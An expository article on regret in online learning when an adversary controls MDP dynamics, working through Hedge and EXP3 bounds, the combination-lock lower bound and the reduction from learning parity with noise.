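# Regret Lower Bounds for Learners Facing Adversarial Dynamics, and What They Mean for Adaptive Defence

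## Regret, changing dynamics and three meanings of "impossible"

Online learning theory studies agents that must act while they are still learning, in an environment that may be adversarial. Because the environment can respond in any way, the theory cannot guarantee a particular reward. It instead measures regret, the gap between the learner's reward and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight and followed throughout. A good algorithm keeps regret small whatever the opponent does, but how small depends on what the opponent controls. The guarantees are strong when the opponent sets only the payoffs, and much weaker when it also decides where each action leads, as an attacker inside a network can do by redirecting traffic.

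### The game and the score

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of a world where actions affect later states. It has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the learner sees the current state, picks an action and collects a reward between 0 and 1. The world then moves to a next state, possibly at random. The reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state, the action and the step. These probabilities are given by the transition function, also called the dynamics. A Markov policy chooses an action from the current state and step alone, while a history-dependent policy may use everything seen so far in the episode.

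Play lasts T episodes. In the basic version the adversary is oblivious, meaning it fixes a transition function P_t and a reward function r_t for every episode t before play begins. At the start of episode t, the learner commits to a policy π_t without knowing P_t or r_t, and follows it to the end. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, use this protocol and distinguish the kinds of feedback the learner may then receive. Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the whole function after the episode, including its values at states it never visited. Under bandit feedback, it sees only what happened on its own path. Rewards and dynamics can come with different feedback, so there are four combinations, and the differences between them matter a great deal.

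Write V_t(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in episode t, under that episode's dynamics and rewards. Then

Regret(T) = max over π of [V_1(π) + … + V_T(π)] − [V_1(π_1) + … + V_T(π_T)].

A small example shows how regret is calculated. The world has two states, Left and Right, and each episode has two steps. Every episode starts in Left, the learner chooses "stay" or "switch", and only the state at the second step gives a reward. In episode 1, Left gives 1 point and Right gives 0. In episodes 2 and 3, Right gives 1 and Left gives 0. Always staying earns 1, 0, 0 and always switching earns 0, 1, 1. A learner that plays switch, stay, switch earns 0, 0, 1. The best fixed policy is to switch, which earns 2 in total, so the learner's regret is 2 − 1 = 1, or a third of a point per episode. Playing stay, switch, switch would have earned 3, but the benchmark excludes it because it changes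 policy between episodes. A learner that played it would have a regret of −1.

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, for instance like √T. The average regret per episode then tends to zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well as if it had known the best fixed policy from the start. If regret is linear, the learner keeps falling short of that policy by a constant amount per episode on average.

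The definition holds the adversary's choices fixed while replacing the learner's policy with the benchmark policy. This is harmless if the adversary is oblivious, but it makes the comparison a little artificial if the adversary reacts to the learner. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) lets the adversary choose rewards based on statistics the learner has already published, yet still scores every policy against the rewards that actually occurred. Policy regret instead accounts for how the adversary would have behaved had the learner played the benchmark policy throughout. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats it as the natural measure against adaptive opponents.

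### Learning among N options

In the simpler problem without states, the learner has N options, and in each of T rounds the adversary gives every option a loss between 0 and 1. (A loss is a missed reward, so losses and rewards are interchangeable here.) Under full information, the standard method is Hedge, also called exponential weights. Each option starts with weight 1. In every round the learner picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each option's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Options that keep incurring high losses are therefore soon picked less often.

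The proof that this works takes only a few lines. After T rounds the total weight is at least the weight of the best option, exp(−η × its total loss). On the other side, the total starts at N, and in each round it shrinks by at least a factor exp(−η × Hedge's expected loss + η²/2). Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

The first term is the regret from starting with the weight spread over N options, and the second is the regret from reacting too sharply to single rounds. Setting η = √(2 ln N / T) balances them and gives the bound √(2T ln N), as derived in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm, so a learner with full information can choose among a very large number of options without the bound growing much.

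Under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked. EXP3 therefore estimates the losses, dividing the observed loss by the probability with which it had picked that option and entering zero for all the others. The estimates are correct on average over the learner's own randomness, and EXP3 feeds them to Hedge as if they were real losses. But when the learner picks an option that had probability 1/100, the estimate is 100 times the actual loss, and these swings enlarge the second term of the bound by a factor of order N. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the resulting bound as 2√(TN log N). This is close to the best possible, because *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) records that no algorithm can get below order √(NT). If the options are unrelated, the learner has to try each of them.

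### Every policy as an option

The options in Hedge and EXP3 can be anything, including whole policies. A deterministic Markov policy assigns one of A actions to each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(HS) such policies. This number is finite for fixed S, A and H, so both algorithms achieve sublinear regret even if the adversary changes the dynamics in every episode.

Regret is modest under full information. Since ln N = HS ln A and the reward in an episode can reach H instead of 1, Hedge's regret is of order √(H³ST log A). Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues applied this idea to a single unbroken stream of play in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013), but they had to assume that the world forgets its past quickly. The episodic game doesn't need that assumption because it restarts after each episode.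 Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour prove a lower bound of the same order, which settles the order of the number of episodes needed in this regime.

Suppose there are two states, two actions and ten steps, which gives 2^20 policies, or about a million. The learner wants to reduce its average regret to a tenth of the largest reward possible in an episode. With full information, Hedge's bound guarantees this after about 2,800 episodes. When the learner sees only its own path, EXP3's bound requires 5.8 billion episodes for the same guarantee.

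That second figure is higher than necessary, because many policies would have taken the same actions on the path the learner saw, and one episode is evidence about all of them. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour therefore divide the observed loss by the combined probability of every policy that agrees with the path. The number of episodes required then depends on the number of action sequences, A^H, which is 1,024 in the example. Their proof lowers the requirement to about 2.8 million episodes. The general bound is of order √(A^H·S·T), leaving out logarithms and factors polynomial in H, and a matching lower bound shows that the exponential dependence on H is unavoidable.

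Changing dynamics also complicate the choice of benchmark. With fixed dynamics, some Markov policy is always among the best, so the benchmark can ignore history without loss. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that with changing dynamics the best policy must be history-dependent. For example, if the adversary alternates between two sets of dynamics, the first few moves of an episode are a clue to which set is in force. Against the best history-dependent policy, the paper obtains regret of order √((SA)^H·T), again with a matching lower bound.

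### What fixed dynamics give the learner

If the adversary controls only the rewards, the learner can avoid the exponential by using occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure lists the probabilities q(h, s, a) that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. The policy's expected reward in an episode is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of q(h, s, a) times the reward for that combination. With fixed dynamics, a policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode, so its expected reward over T episodes can be calculated from q and the total reward for each combination. There are only H × S × A of these totals, and the learner can use them to evaluate every policy, even if there are 2^1000. The set of possible occupancy measures is also fixed and convex, so standard optimisation methods can search it. If the learner does not know the dynamics, it can estimate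 them, because every episode is another sample from the same transition function.

The resulting regret is of order √T, with a polynomial factor in S, A and H, and current work is mostly about the size of that factor. In this paragraph's bounds, S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. In *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) study a learner that does not know the dynamics but sees the full reward function after each episode. The leading term in their regret bound is √(H³SAT), and the lower bound is of order H√(SAT), which leaves a gap of only √H. For a learner that sees rewards only on its own path, the best known bound with unknown dynamics is HS√(AT), up to logarithms. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) reaches the same leading term with policy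 optimisation, a family of methods that improves the policy state by state. With known dynamics, its regret bound also matches the lower bound √(HSAT), up to logarithms, as long as H is not much larger than A.

The number of episodes required grows much faster with episode length when the dynamics are adversarial than when they are fixed but unknown. If the two-state example is lengthened from ten steps to twenty, with path-only feedback in both cases, the number rises by a factor of about 2,000 under adversarial dynamics, compared with a factor of four under the bound HS√(AT) for fixed dynamics.

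The example with two states, Left and Right, shows the problem. Suppose the adversary uses two kinds of episode equally often. In a normal episode, "stay" keeps the learner in Left and "switch" takes it to Right, and Right gives a reward of 1 while Left gives 0. In a crossed episode, "stay" leads to Right and "switch" leads to Left, and the rewards are also swapped. The policy "switch" therefore earns 1 in every episode, and "stay" earns 0. But the ledger records only that each state gives a reward of 1 half the time and that each policy reaches each state half the time. Multiplying these averages predicts a reward of one half for both policies, because the averages leave out the correlation the adversary created between the dynamics and the rewards.

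With only two options, Hedge or EXP3 would settle on "switch" within a few dozen episodes. But the learner has lost its efficient way of keeping track of policies. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour explain that the benchmark policy no longer has a single occupancy measure, and that the set of possible occupancy measures also changes from episode to episode, so it is unclear what an algorithm should optimise over. Policy optimisation fails for a similar reason, since its analysis needs the benchmark's occupancy measure to stay fixed. The learner can fall back on tracking whole sequences of actions, but there are A^H of them.

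### Three claims in similar words

Papers on adversarial dynamics often report that sublinear regret is hard, intractable or out of reach. They can mean three different things by this, so the literature at first seems to contradict itself. For instance, others had called sublinear regret under fully adversarial dynamics intractable several years before Wang and colleagues concluded that a learner can achieve it.

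**Exponential regret.** The regret cannot be both polynomial in S, A and H and sublinear in T. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a statement of this kind for games in which an unseen opponent's actions help determine the next state. Its lower bound is of order min(√(2^H·T), T), which is linear until T reaches roughly 2^H and sublinear afterwards. This rules out any bound that is polynomial in S, A and H times a power of T below one, but is compatible with the exponential bounds above. The practical importance of the result depends on the horizon. The threshold is about 32 episodes for H = 5 and about 10^15 for H = 50, which would take some 36 million years at one episode per second.

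**Intractable computation.** A polynomial, sublinear bound exists, but researchers do not believe that an efficient algorithm can achieve it. A typical example is Hedge over all policies under full information. In the ten-step example, a laptop could hold the million weights. With a hundred states instead of two, there are 2^1000 policies, and no machine can store a weight for each, although the number of episodes in the bound has grown only fifty-fold. A cleverer algorithm might avoid storing a weight for every policy, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They show that an efficient method would also solve noisy parity, a problem whose difficulty cryptographers have relied on. This evidence is conditional on noisy parity being hard, though later papers sometimes cite it as if it were unconditional.

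One meaning of "impossible" is **permanent linear regret**, where regret is linear for every T and neither more time nor more computing power helps. The simplest case is policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Suppose the adversary secretly picks one of two actions. If the learner starts with that action, it receives a reward of 1 in every later episode. Otherwise it receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. Ordinary regret is then zero, because every policy earns 0 on the sequence that actually occurred.

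These claims are easy to confuse. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) makes both of the first two. It shows that competing with the best fixed Markov policy takes too many episodes when the learner sees only the opponent's actions, and that it remains computationally hard in a far more benign setting. Upper bounds can also be mistaken for impossibility results. Earlier algorithms had regret bounds of order √T + C^P, where C^P, the corruption budget, is the total amount by which the dynamics depart from one fixed transition function. If the adversary changes the dynamics heavily in every episode, C^P is of order T and the bound becomes linear. This means only that the analysis is no longer informative, not that linear regret is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues started from this gap and found an algorithm with sublinear regret where the earlier bounds were linear.

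| What the adversary controls | What the learner sees | Regret, up to logarithms | In what sense "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, dynamics fixed | Its own path | Order √T, polynomial in S, A, H | Not impossible |
| Rewards and dynamics | Both functions in full, after the episode | √(H³·S·T) | Intractable computation |
| Rewards and dynamics | Its own path, Markov benchmark | √(A^H·S·T), and factors polynomial in H | Exponential regret |
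| Rewards and dynamics | Its own path, history-dependent benchmark | √((SA)^H·T) | Exponential regret |
| Reactions to the learner, with unlimited memory | Its own path, scored by policy regret | Order T | Permanent linear regret |

The two mixed kinds of feedback show that a learner can do without the rewards it missed, but its regret grows exponentially with H if it doesn't know where its other actions would have led. When the learner sees the dynamics in full but rewards only on its own path, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour still obtain a polynomial bound, of order √(H³S²AT log A). The computational obstacle remains, since having less information cannot make the computation easier. When the learner sees every reward but only its own transitions, the lower bound is √(A^(H−1)·S·T), which is nearly as bad as seeing neither in full.

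## Why a learner may need exponentially many episodes

An adversary that controls the dynamics can stop a learner from finding out which of its actions were mistakes. If the learner sees only its own path, it has to get a whole sequence of actions right before its reward improves, and with two actions the number of possible sequences doubles with each step. Tian and colleagues prove this with a combination lock, a small MDP in which one unknown sequence of actions leads to the reward. The construction below simplifies theirs slightly, which changes only the constants.

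### The combination lock

The lock has two states and two actions, both labelled 0 and 1. At each step, one state is live and the other is dead. From the live state, the correct action takes the learner to the next step's live state, and the wrong action takes it to the next step's dead state. From a dead state, both actions lead to the next step's dead state. The learner earns a reward only if it is in the live state at the last step and takes the correct action there.

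The adversary uses two strings of H bits. The first, X = (x_1, …, x_H), is the combination, which the adversary chooses once and keeps secret. The second, Y = (y_1, …, y_H), lists the label of the live state at each step. Every episode begins in state 0, which is live, so y_1 is always 0. For each episode, the adversary sets the other bits of Y with new tosses of a fair coin.

In the live state, the correct action is x_h XOR y_h, where y_h is the state's label. XOR (exclusive or) gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, so the correct action is x_h when the label is 0 and the opposite of x_h when the label is 1.

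The learner never sees Y, but the best policy doesn't depend on it. In a state with label w at step h, that policy takes the action x_h XOR w. If all its earlier actions were correct, w is the live label, so this action is correct too. One fixed Markov policy therefore opens the lock in every episode, even though the dynamics keep changing.

Anything else the learner does amounts to trying a different combination. Taking action a in a state with label w is in effect a guess that x_h is a XOR w. Each episode produces an H-bit guess G, and the learner wins only if G equals X.

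### Three steps by hand

Take H = 3 and X = 101, and suppose for now that a win gives a reward of exactly 1 and every other outcome gives 0. In one episode the live labels are 0, 1, 1, so the correct actions are 1, 1, 0. A learner that tries the combination 001 begins with action 0, which is wrong, and moves to the dead state of step 2. The live label there is 1, so the learner sees a 0. It takes action 0, moves to the dead state of step 3 and again sees a 0. It then takes action 1 and gets a reward of 0, having seen the states 0, 0, 0.

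A learner doing everything right in an episode with live labels 0, 0, 0 would have seen the same states. The table lists the four possible versions of Y, which are equally likely, and the states a learner sees under three guesses.

| Live labels Y | States seen with the correct guess 101 | States seen with 001 (first digit wrong) | States seen with 111 (second digit wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
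| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Each of the last three columns contains the same four sequences once, so the learner cannot tell from the states whether its guess was right or where it went wrong. Each failed episode eliminates one of the eight combinations. If every combination is equally likely, the learner fails 3.5 times on average before it first succeeds.

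The learner would do far better if the labels stayed the same. If the live state always had label 0 and the learner knew this, a 1 would immediately expose a mistake, and the learner could correct the combination digit by digit. It would fail at most H times, or at most 20 times on a lock with 20 steps. When the labels change in every episode, the learner fails about 524,000 times on average on the same lock.

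### Why the states reveal nothing

The argument for general H goes one step at a time. When a learner moves from step h to step h + 1, whether it ends up in the live state depends on X, its actions and the bits y_1 to y_h. The next label it sees is y_(h+1) if it is live and the opposite of y_(h+1) if it is dead. The adversary drew y_(h+1) with a fair coin, independently of all earlier events. Both y_(h+1) and its opposite are therefore 0 with probability one half, and so is the next label, whatever X is and whatever the learner has done.

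Applying this to every step shows that the observed states are H − 1 fair coin tosses, independent of X and of the learner's actions. Only the final reward depends on X, and only through whether G equals X.

This argument doesn't restrict how the learner chooses its actions. The learner may remember every state, action and reward from earlier steps and episodes, and Tian and colleagues note that their bound also covers such learners. The adversary can draw X and every Y before the first episode, so it doesn't need to observe or react to the learner.

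### From the lock to a bandit with 2^H options

If rewards were deterministic, the learner would stop losing once it found the combination, so its regret could never exceed 2^H − 1, however long play lasted. To make regret keep growing with T, the adversary adds noise. A wrong guess earns 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0, and the correct guess earns 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + ε, so a single win no longer proves that the combination is right.

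The resulting problem is a bandit with N = 2^H unrelated options. Tian and colleagues prove this by showing how to use any learner for the lock to play such a bandit. In each round, a program generates a random sequence of states and shows them to the learner one at a time. It records the learner's actions, works out the guess G, picks option G in the bandit and passes the bandit's reward back to the learner. The lock's real states are also coin tosses, so the learner cannot distinguish this simulation from the lock, and its regret is the same in both. Any lower bound for the bandit therefore also applies to the lock.

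The paper takes the bandit bound from the standard theory, but the reasoning is short enough to write out. Compare the real lock with a dummy lock in which every combination wins half the time. On the dummy, the learner has no reason to prefer any combination, and over T episodes it tries the N combinations T/N times each on average. The real lock differs only in the results for X, and for a typical X the learner has only about T/N of these results to go on. When the probability of winning shifts by ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε² results to notice. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently a learner can behave when the evidence differs only slightly, makes this exact. Averaged over all possible X, the learner plays the correct combination in at most a fraction 1/N + 1.08·ε·√(T/N) of the episodes. In every other episode it loses ε, so

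average regret over all X ≥ εT × (1 − 1/N − 1.08·ε·√(T/N)), for any ε up to 1/4.

The adversary can choose ε based on the number of episodes, T. If T is no larger than N, it sets ε = 1/4. The bracket is then at least about 0.73 for large N, and the learner loses at least 0.18 per episode on average, so its regret is linear in T. If T is several times larger than N, the best choice is ε = 0.46·√(N/T), which gives regret of at least about 0.23·√(NT). Together, these cases give the bound of order min(√(2^H·T), T). Since the bound holds on average over X and the adversary's coin tosses, it also holds for at least one fixed X and one fixed list of tosses.

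For H = 20, the linear phase lasts about a million episodes, or twelve days at one episode per second. Over that phase, the learner loses at least 0.18 per episode on average, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Bringing the guaranteed average loss down to 0.01 would take more than 500 million episodes. For H = 50, the linear phase would last roughly 36,000 years even at a thousand episodes per second.

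### What kind of guarantee the lock rules out

An adversary with a long enough lock can break any guarantee of the form p(S, A, H)·T^a, where p is a polynomial and a is some number below 1. Suppose an algorithm came with such a guarantee. The lock has S = A = 2, so p becomes a polynomial in H alone. Now choose T = 2^(H/2), which is well inside the linear phase. The learner's regret is at least c·2^(H/2) for some constant c, but the guarantee promises at most p(2, 2, H)·2^(aH/2). Both can be true only if

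c·2^((1−a)H/2) ≤ p(2, 2, H).

The left side grows exponentially with H and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once H is large enough. For example, with H = 100 and T = 2^50, a guarantee of H³·√T would limit regret to at most 3.4 × 10^13, but the learner's regret on the lock is about 2.8 × 10^14.

The guarantee has to hold for every H and every T, and the adversary chooses H, T and ε after seeing the guarantee. If H is fixed first and T then grows, EXP3 over all policies still achieves sublinear regret. On any single lock, ε is fixed too, so a standard bandit algorithm eventually identifies the correct combination and rarely plays anything else, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The bound √(2^H·T) arises because the adversary chooses a smaller ε when T is larger, which makes the correct combination harder to detect.

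Unlimited computing power would not help either, since the learner would still have to try the combinations of the lock one by one.

### An opponent who turns the lock by hand

So far the adversary has changed the rules of the environment between episodes, which few real opponents could do. Tian and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. They move the lock into a two-player Markov game, an MDP in which the next state and the reward depend on both players' actions. The rules of the game stay fixed, and only the opponent's policy changes. The learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions.

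At each step the learner has two actions, and each can lead to either of two next states. This gives only four ways to assign a next state to each action, and the opponent has one move for each assignment.

| Learner's action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label stays the same | Label changes | Label stays the same | Label changes |
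| 1 | Label stays the same | Label changes | Label changes | Label stays the same |

Suppose the live state has label 0, the next live state will have label 1, and the correct action is 1. Action 1 should then change the label and action 0 should leave it unchanged, so the opponent plays move 3. In a dead state, the learner's action must make no difference, so the opponent plays move 1 or 2, depending on where the next dead state is. The opponent can choose its move before it knows the learner's action. At the last step, four moves of the same kind determine whether the reward is 0 or 1, and the opponent chooses among them at random to produce the required probabilities.

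Knowing the rules in advance wouldn't help the learner. The table above is the same for every combination, because X is hidden entirely in the opponent's choice of moves. A learner that has memorised the table still starts with 2^H possible combinations.

A learner that could see the opponent's moves would do better against this lock. Moves 3 and 4 occur only in live states, so the learner would know exactly where it had gone wrong and could find all but the last digit in at most H − 1 failed episodes. Seeing the moves does not remove the difficulty in general, since *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* proves hardness even when the learner can see the opponent's actions.

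Oddly for an adversary, the opponent here could make the learner lose every episode but keeps one policy advantageous for the entire game. A learner that never finds this policy still wins about half its episodes and misses only the extra ε it could have gained. The lower bound therefore measures missed gains and doesn't estimate how much harm an opponent can do. Tian and colleagues use the result to justify a weaker benchmark, the game's minimax value, and obtain sublinear regret against it. They also note that the bound doesn't apply to self-play, where one designer controls both players.

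### Why the number of action sequences sets the rate

Schlisselberg and colleagues extend the lock to larger MDPs. With A actions there are A^H combinations, so the lower bound becomes √(A^H·T). They also simplify the lock by dropping the XOR. The correct action at step h is the same in both states, and the random labels alone are enough to hide the learner's mistakes. To bring in the number of states, they divide S states into S/2 pairs. Each pair gets its own lock with its own combination and is used in 2T/S of the episodes. What the learner discovers about one lock is no use for the others, so the regrets add up to

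(S/2) × √(A^H·2T/S), which is of order √(A^H·S·T).

Their variant of EXP3, which learns about many policies from one path, comes close to this. The first term of Hedge's regret bound is (HS ln A)/η, since there are A^(HS) policies. The second, which reflects the swings in the estimated losses, would be enormous if each policy had its own estimate. But once the dynamics of an episode are set, and assuming for simplicity that they are deterministic, every policy comes down to one of A^H sequences of actions. All policies with the same sequence share an estimate. A sequence that the algorithm plays with probability p has an estimate of (loss)/p when it is played, and it contributes p × (loss/p)² with probability p, which averages out to the squared loss. This is at most H², and p has disappeared. Adding up all the sequences gives

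expected regret ≤ (HS ln A)/η + η·T·A^H·H²/2.

With the best η, the upper bound is √(2H³·A^H·S·T·ln A). It differs from the lower bound only by a factor of order H^(3/2)·√(ln A), which is small compared with A^(H/2) when H is large.

### Policies that remember

All of these bounds compare the learner with the best Markov policy. A small example shows how much better a policy with memory can do when the dynamics change. Each episode has three steps and starts in the state Left. Whatever the learner does, it goes to Left at step 2 in odd-numbered episodes and to Right in even-numbered ones, and it is always in Left at step 3. At that step, action 0 gives a reward of 1 in odd-numbered episodes and action 1 gives a reward of 1 in even-numbered ones. All other rewards are 0.

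At step 3, a Markov policy can use only the current state, Left, to choose its action. That state doesn't identify the kind of episode, so the policy earns half a point per episode. A policy that remembers the state at step 2 earns a full point every time. A learner that earns half a point per episode has zero regret against the best Markov policy and T/2 against the best policy with memory.

The adversary must change the dynamics to do this. If only the rewards changed, memory would not help, because every history-dependent policy would have a Markov counterpart that, at each step, visits each state and takes each action there just as often as the original policy does.

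The stronger benchmark makes learning slower. Wang and colleagues reach their rate of √((SA)^H·T) with a version of follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of methods that favours whatever has worked best so far but penalises committing too heavily to it. They also show that the usual methods for contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information before each choice, do not achieve this rate. Treating the states of an episode as this information would ignore that the learner's own actions help determine which states it sees.

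The calculation from the previous subsection helps explain where S^H comes from. A deterministic policy with memory chooses an action for every possible sequence of states so far, and there are 1 + S + … + S^(H−1) such sequences. The number of policies is A raised to that power, so its logarithm grows like S^(H−1). But in each episode, every policy produces one of only A^H action sequences. Multiplying the two terms gives a regret bound of order √((SA)^H·T), apart from smaller factors. In the running example with two states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2^1023 policies with memory. This bound guarantees an average regret of a tenth of the largest possible reward after about 145 million episodes, compared with 2.8 million against Markov policies.

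EXP3 over all policies with memory already achieves sublinear regret, but with 2^1023 options, its bound does not fall below the trivial bound until T exceeds 10^300. The new algorithm from Wang and colleagues has regret exponential in H, compared with doubly exponential for EXP3, and the matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

### What the learner gains by seeing more

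The table lists the rates for fully adversarial dynamics, without constants. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove or complete the results in the first four rows, and the first row also relies on an earlier upper bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

| Dynamics seen | Rewards seen | Benchmark | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | In full | Markov | √(H³·S·T·log A) | √(H³·S·T·log A) |
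| In full | Own path | Markov | √(H³·S·A·T) | √(H³·S²·A·T·log A) |
| Own path | In full | Markov | √(A^(H−1)·S·T) | √(H³·A^H·S·T·log A) |
| Own path | Own path | Markov | √(A^H·S·T) | √(H³·A^H·S·T·log A) |
| Own path | Own path | History-dependent | √((SA)^H·T) | √((SA)^H·T) |

In the example with two states, two actions and ten steps, a learner needs about 11,000 episodes if it sees the full dynamics but sees rewards only on its own path. That is four times as many as it needs with full information, but far fewer than the 2.8 million it needs if it sees both the dynamics and the rewards only on its own path.

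The lock explains most of the jump from thousands to millions. A learner that sees the full dynamics after an episode knows where each action would have led from each state. At every step but the last, the dead state is the one where both actions lead to the same place. In the other state, the correct action leads to the next live state. The learner can therefore work out all but the last digit of the combination after a single episode, even if it failed at the first step.

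Seeing all the rewards is much less useful, because the adversary can hide the result of the guess in the dynamics. It keeps the rewards the same in every episode, with a reward of 1 in one final state and 0 in the other, so seeing them all reveals nothing about X. The last transition leads at random to one of these two states, with a slightly higher chance of reaching the rewarding one if the learner has made no mistake. Hiding the result this way uses up one step of the lock, so the exponent in the third row is H − 1.

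When the learner does see the dynamics, the lower bounds come from a much milder construction. Schlisselberg and colleagues divide the T episodes into about HS blocks, each with a separate problem in which the learner must find the best of A actions at a single state and step. The result of that choice determines the rewards for about half the episode, so each mistake adds regret proportional to H. With full information, the regret in each block is of order H·√((T/HS)·log A), and adding up the HS blocks gives the first row of the table. When the learner sees rewards only on its own path, √A replaces √(log A), and the bound holds even if the learner knows the dynamics of every episode in advance. This bound is only √H times larger than the classical lower bound for fixed dynamics. The extra factor appears because an adversary that controls the dynamics can set a new problem at each step as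 well as in each state.

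## Why enough information can still leave the problem intractable

With full information, Hedge's bound guarantees an average regret of at most a fraction δ of the largest possible reward after 2HS·ln A/δ² episodes. Doubling the number of states only doubles this number of episodes, but it squares the number of policies, and Hedge needs a weight for each policy.

Calculating a single weight is easy. After an episode, the learner knows where every action would have led, so it can work backwards from the last step to find what any given policy would have earned. Drawing a policy at random according to the weights is harder, and there is no known shortcut when the dynamics change. The evidence against any efficient method, whether or not it uses weights, is the link that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found between the learning problem and noisy parity, also called learning parity with noise.

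### Learning parity with noise

The parity of a bit string is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In learning parity with noise, a solver receives random n-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of the bits in a secret set of positions. Noise flips each label with some probability α below one half. The solver has to find a rule that predicts the noise-free labels of new strings.

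Without noise, each labelled string would be a linear equation, and the solver could easily find the secret set by Gaussian elimination from little more than n strings. But elimination adds equations together, which also combines their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is right only 50.0007% of the time.

The solver could instead test every possible set against the labels. The correct set matches 90% of them on average, and any other set matches half. For n = 100, a thousand strings are enough to identify the correct set with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, but there are 2^100 sets to test. Finding a nearly correct set doesn't help, because a set with 49 of the 50 secret positions matches the labels no more often than a random set does.

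The conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in n. The fastest algorithm Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues could cite in 2013 ran in 2^O(n/log n) time, only a modest improvement on trying all 2^n sets.

### Parity as a path through an MDP

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues connect the two problems by turning each labelled string into one episode. Their version uses paths through a graph and translates directly into an MDP with two states, Even and Odd. The episode starts in Even. At step i, the learner chooses "keep", which leaves the state unchanged, or "flip", which switches the state only if the i-th bit of the string is 1. Choosing flip therefore includes that bit in the parity. After the last bit, the learner earns 1 if its final state matches the label (Even for 0, Odd for 1) and 0 otherwise.

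The bits of the string set the dynamics of the episode, and the label sets the rewards. A policy that flips at exactly the secret positions always ends in the state for the correct parity. It earns 1 unless noise has flipped the label, so it averages 1 − α per episode.

In an example with three bits, suppose the secret positions are 1 and 3. The matching policy is flip, keep, flip. The table shows this policy over five episodes, with noise in the third, and compares it with flip, flip, keep, the policy for positions 1 and 2.

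| Bits | Correct parity | Label | States under flip, keep, flip | Its reward | Reward of flip, flip, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | Even, Odd, Odd, Even | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | Even, Odd, Odd, Odd | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | Even, Even, Even, Odd | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Even, Odd, Odd, Odd | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | Even, Odd, Odd, Even | 1 | 1 |

The correct policy earns 4 points, while the policies for the other seven sets of positions earn at most 3 each. With only eight candidates, a learner can track the score of each one.

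With 100 bits, Hedge over the 2^100 policies of this kind would need only about 14,000 episodes to bring its average regret below 0.1, compared with on the order of 10^30 for a combination lock with 100 steps. But updating all of Hedge's weights once would take about 40,000 years, even at a billion billion weights per second.

In the game that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse, the learner sees the graph before choosing its path, so it knows exactly which actions lead to Even and which to Odd. Only the label is hidden, so the learner's difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about the dynamics. The adversary also needs little computation, since it only has to draw random bits, compute one parity and occasionally flip the result.

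### From low regret to a solved parity problem

Suppose an algorithm ran in polynomial time and had regret polynomial in S, A and H and sublinear in T. A solver could feed it labelled strings as episodes, and its average regret would be small after polynomially many of them. The solver would then pick one of the algorithm's past strategies at random. To predict the parity of a new string, it would simulate the episode with that strategy and read the prediction from the final state.

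*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) works out how accurate such predictions are. A prediction that differs from the correct parity matches the label with probability α instead of 1 − α, so it loses 1 − 2α on average. An average regret of ε therefore means that the predictions are wrong for a fraction ε/(1 − 2α) of strings. With 10% noise (α = 0.1) and an average regret of 0.01, they are wrong for 1.25% of strings.

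A single run might fail, but the solver can repeat the procedure and test the resulting predictors on fresh strings. In the proof by Bai and colleagues, each run succeeds with probability at least 1/4, so the chance that 17 runs all fail is below 1%. Even with the repeated runs and tests, the solver would take polynomial time, which contradicts the conjecture.

### The same problem with a second player

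Bai and colleagues also move the parity problem into a Markov game whose rules never change. The state flips only if the learner chooses flip and the opponent chooses the second of its two actions. The opponent plays the bits of the string one by one, and its last action encodes the label. The learner can see the opponent's actions, and in the proof it sees all but the last of them before the episode begins.

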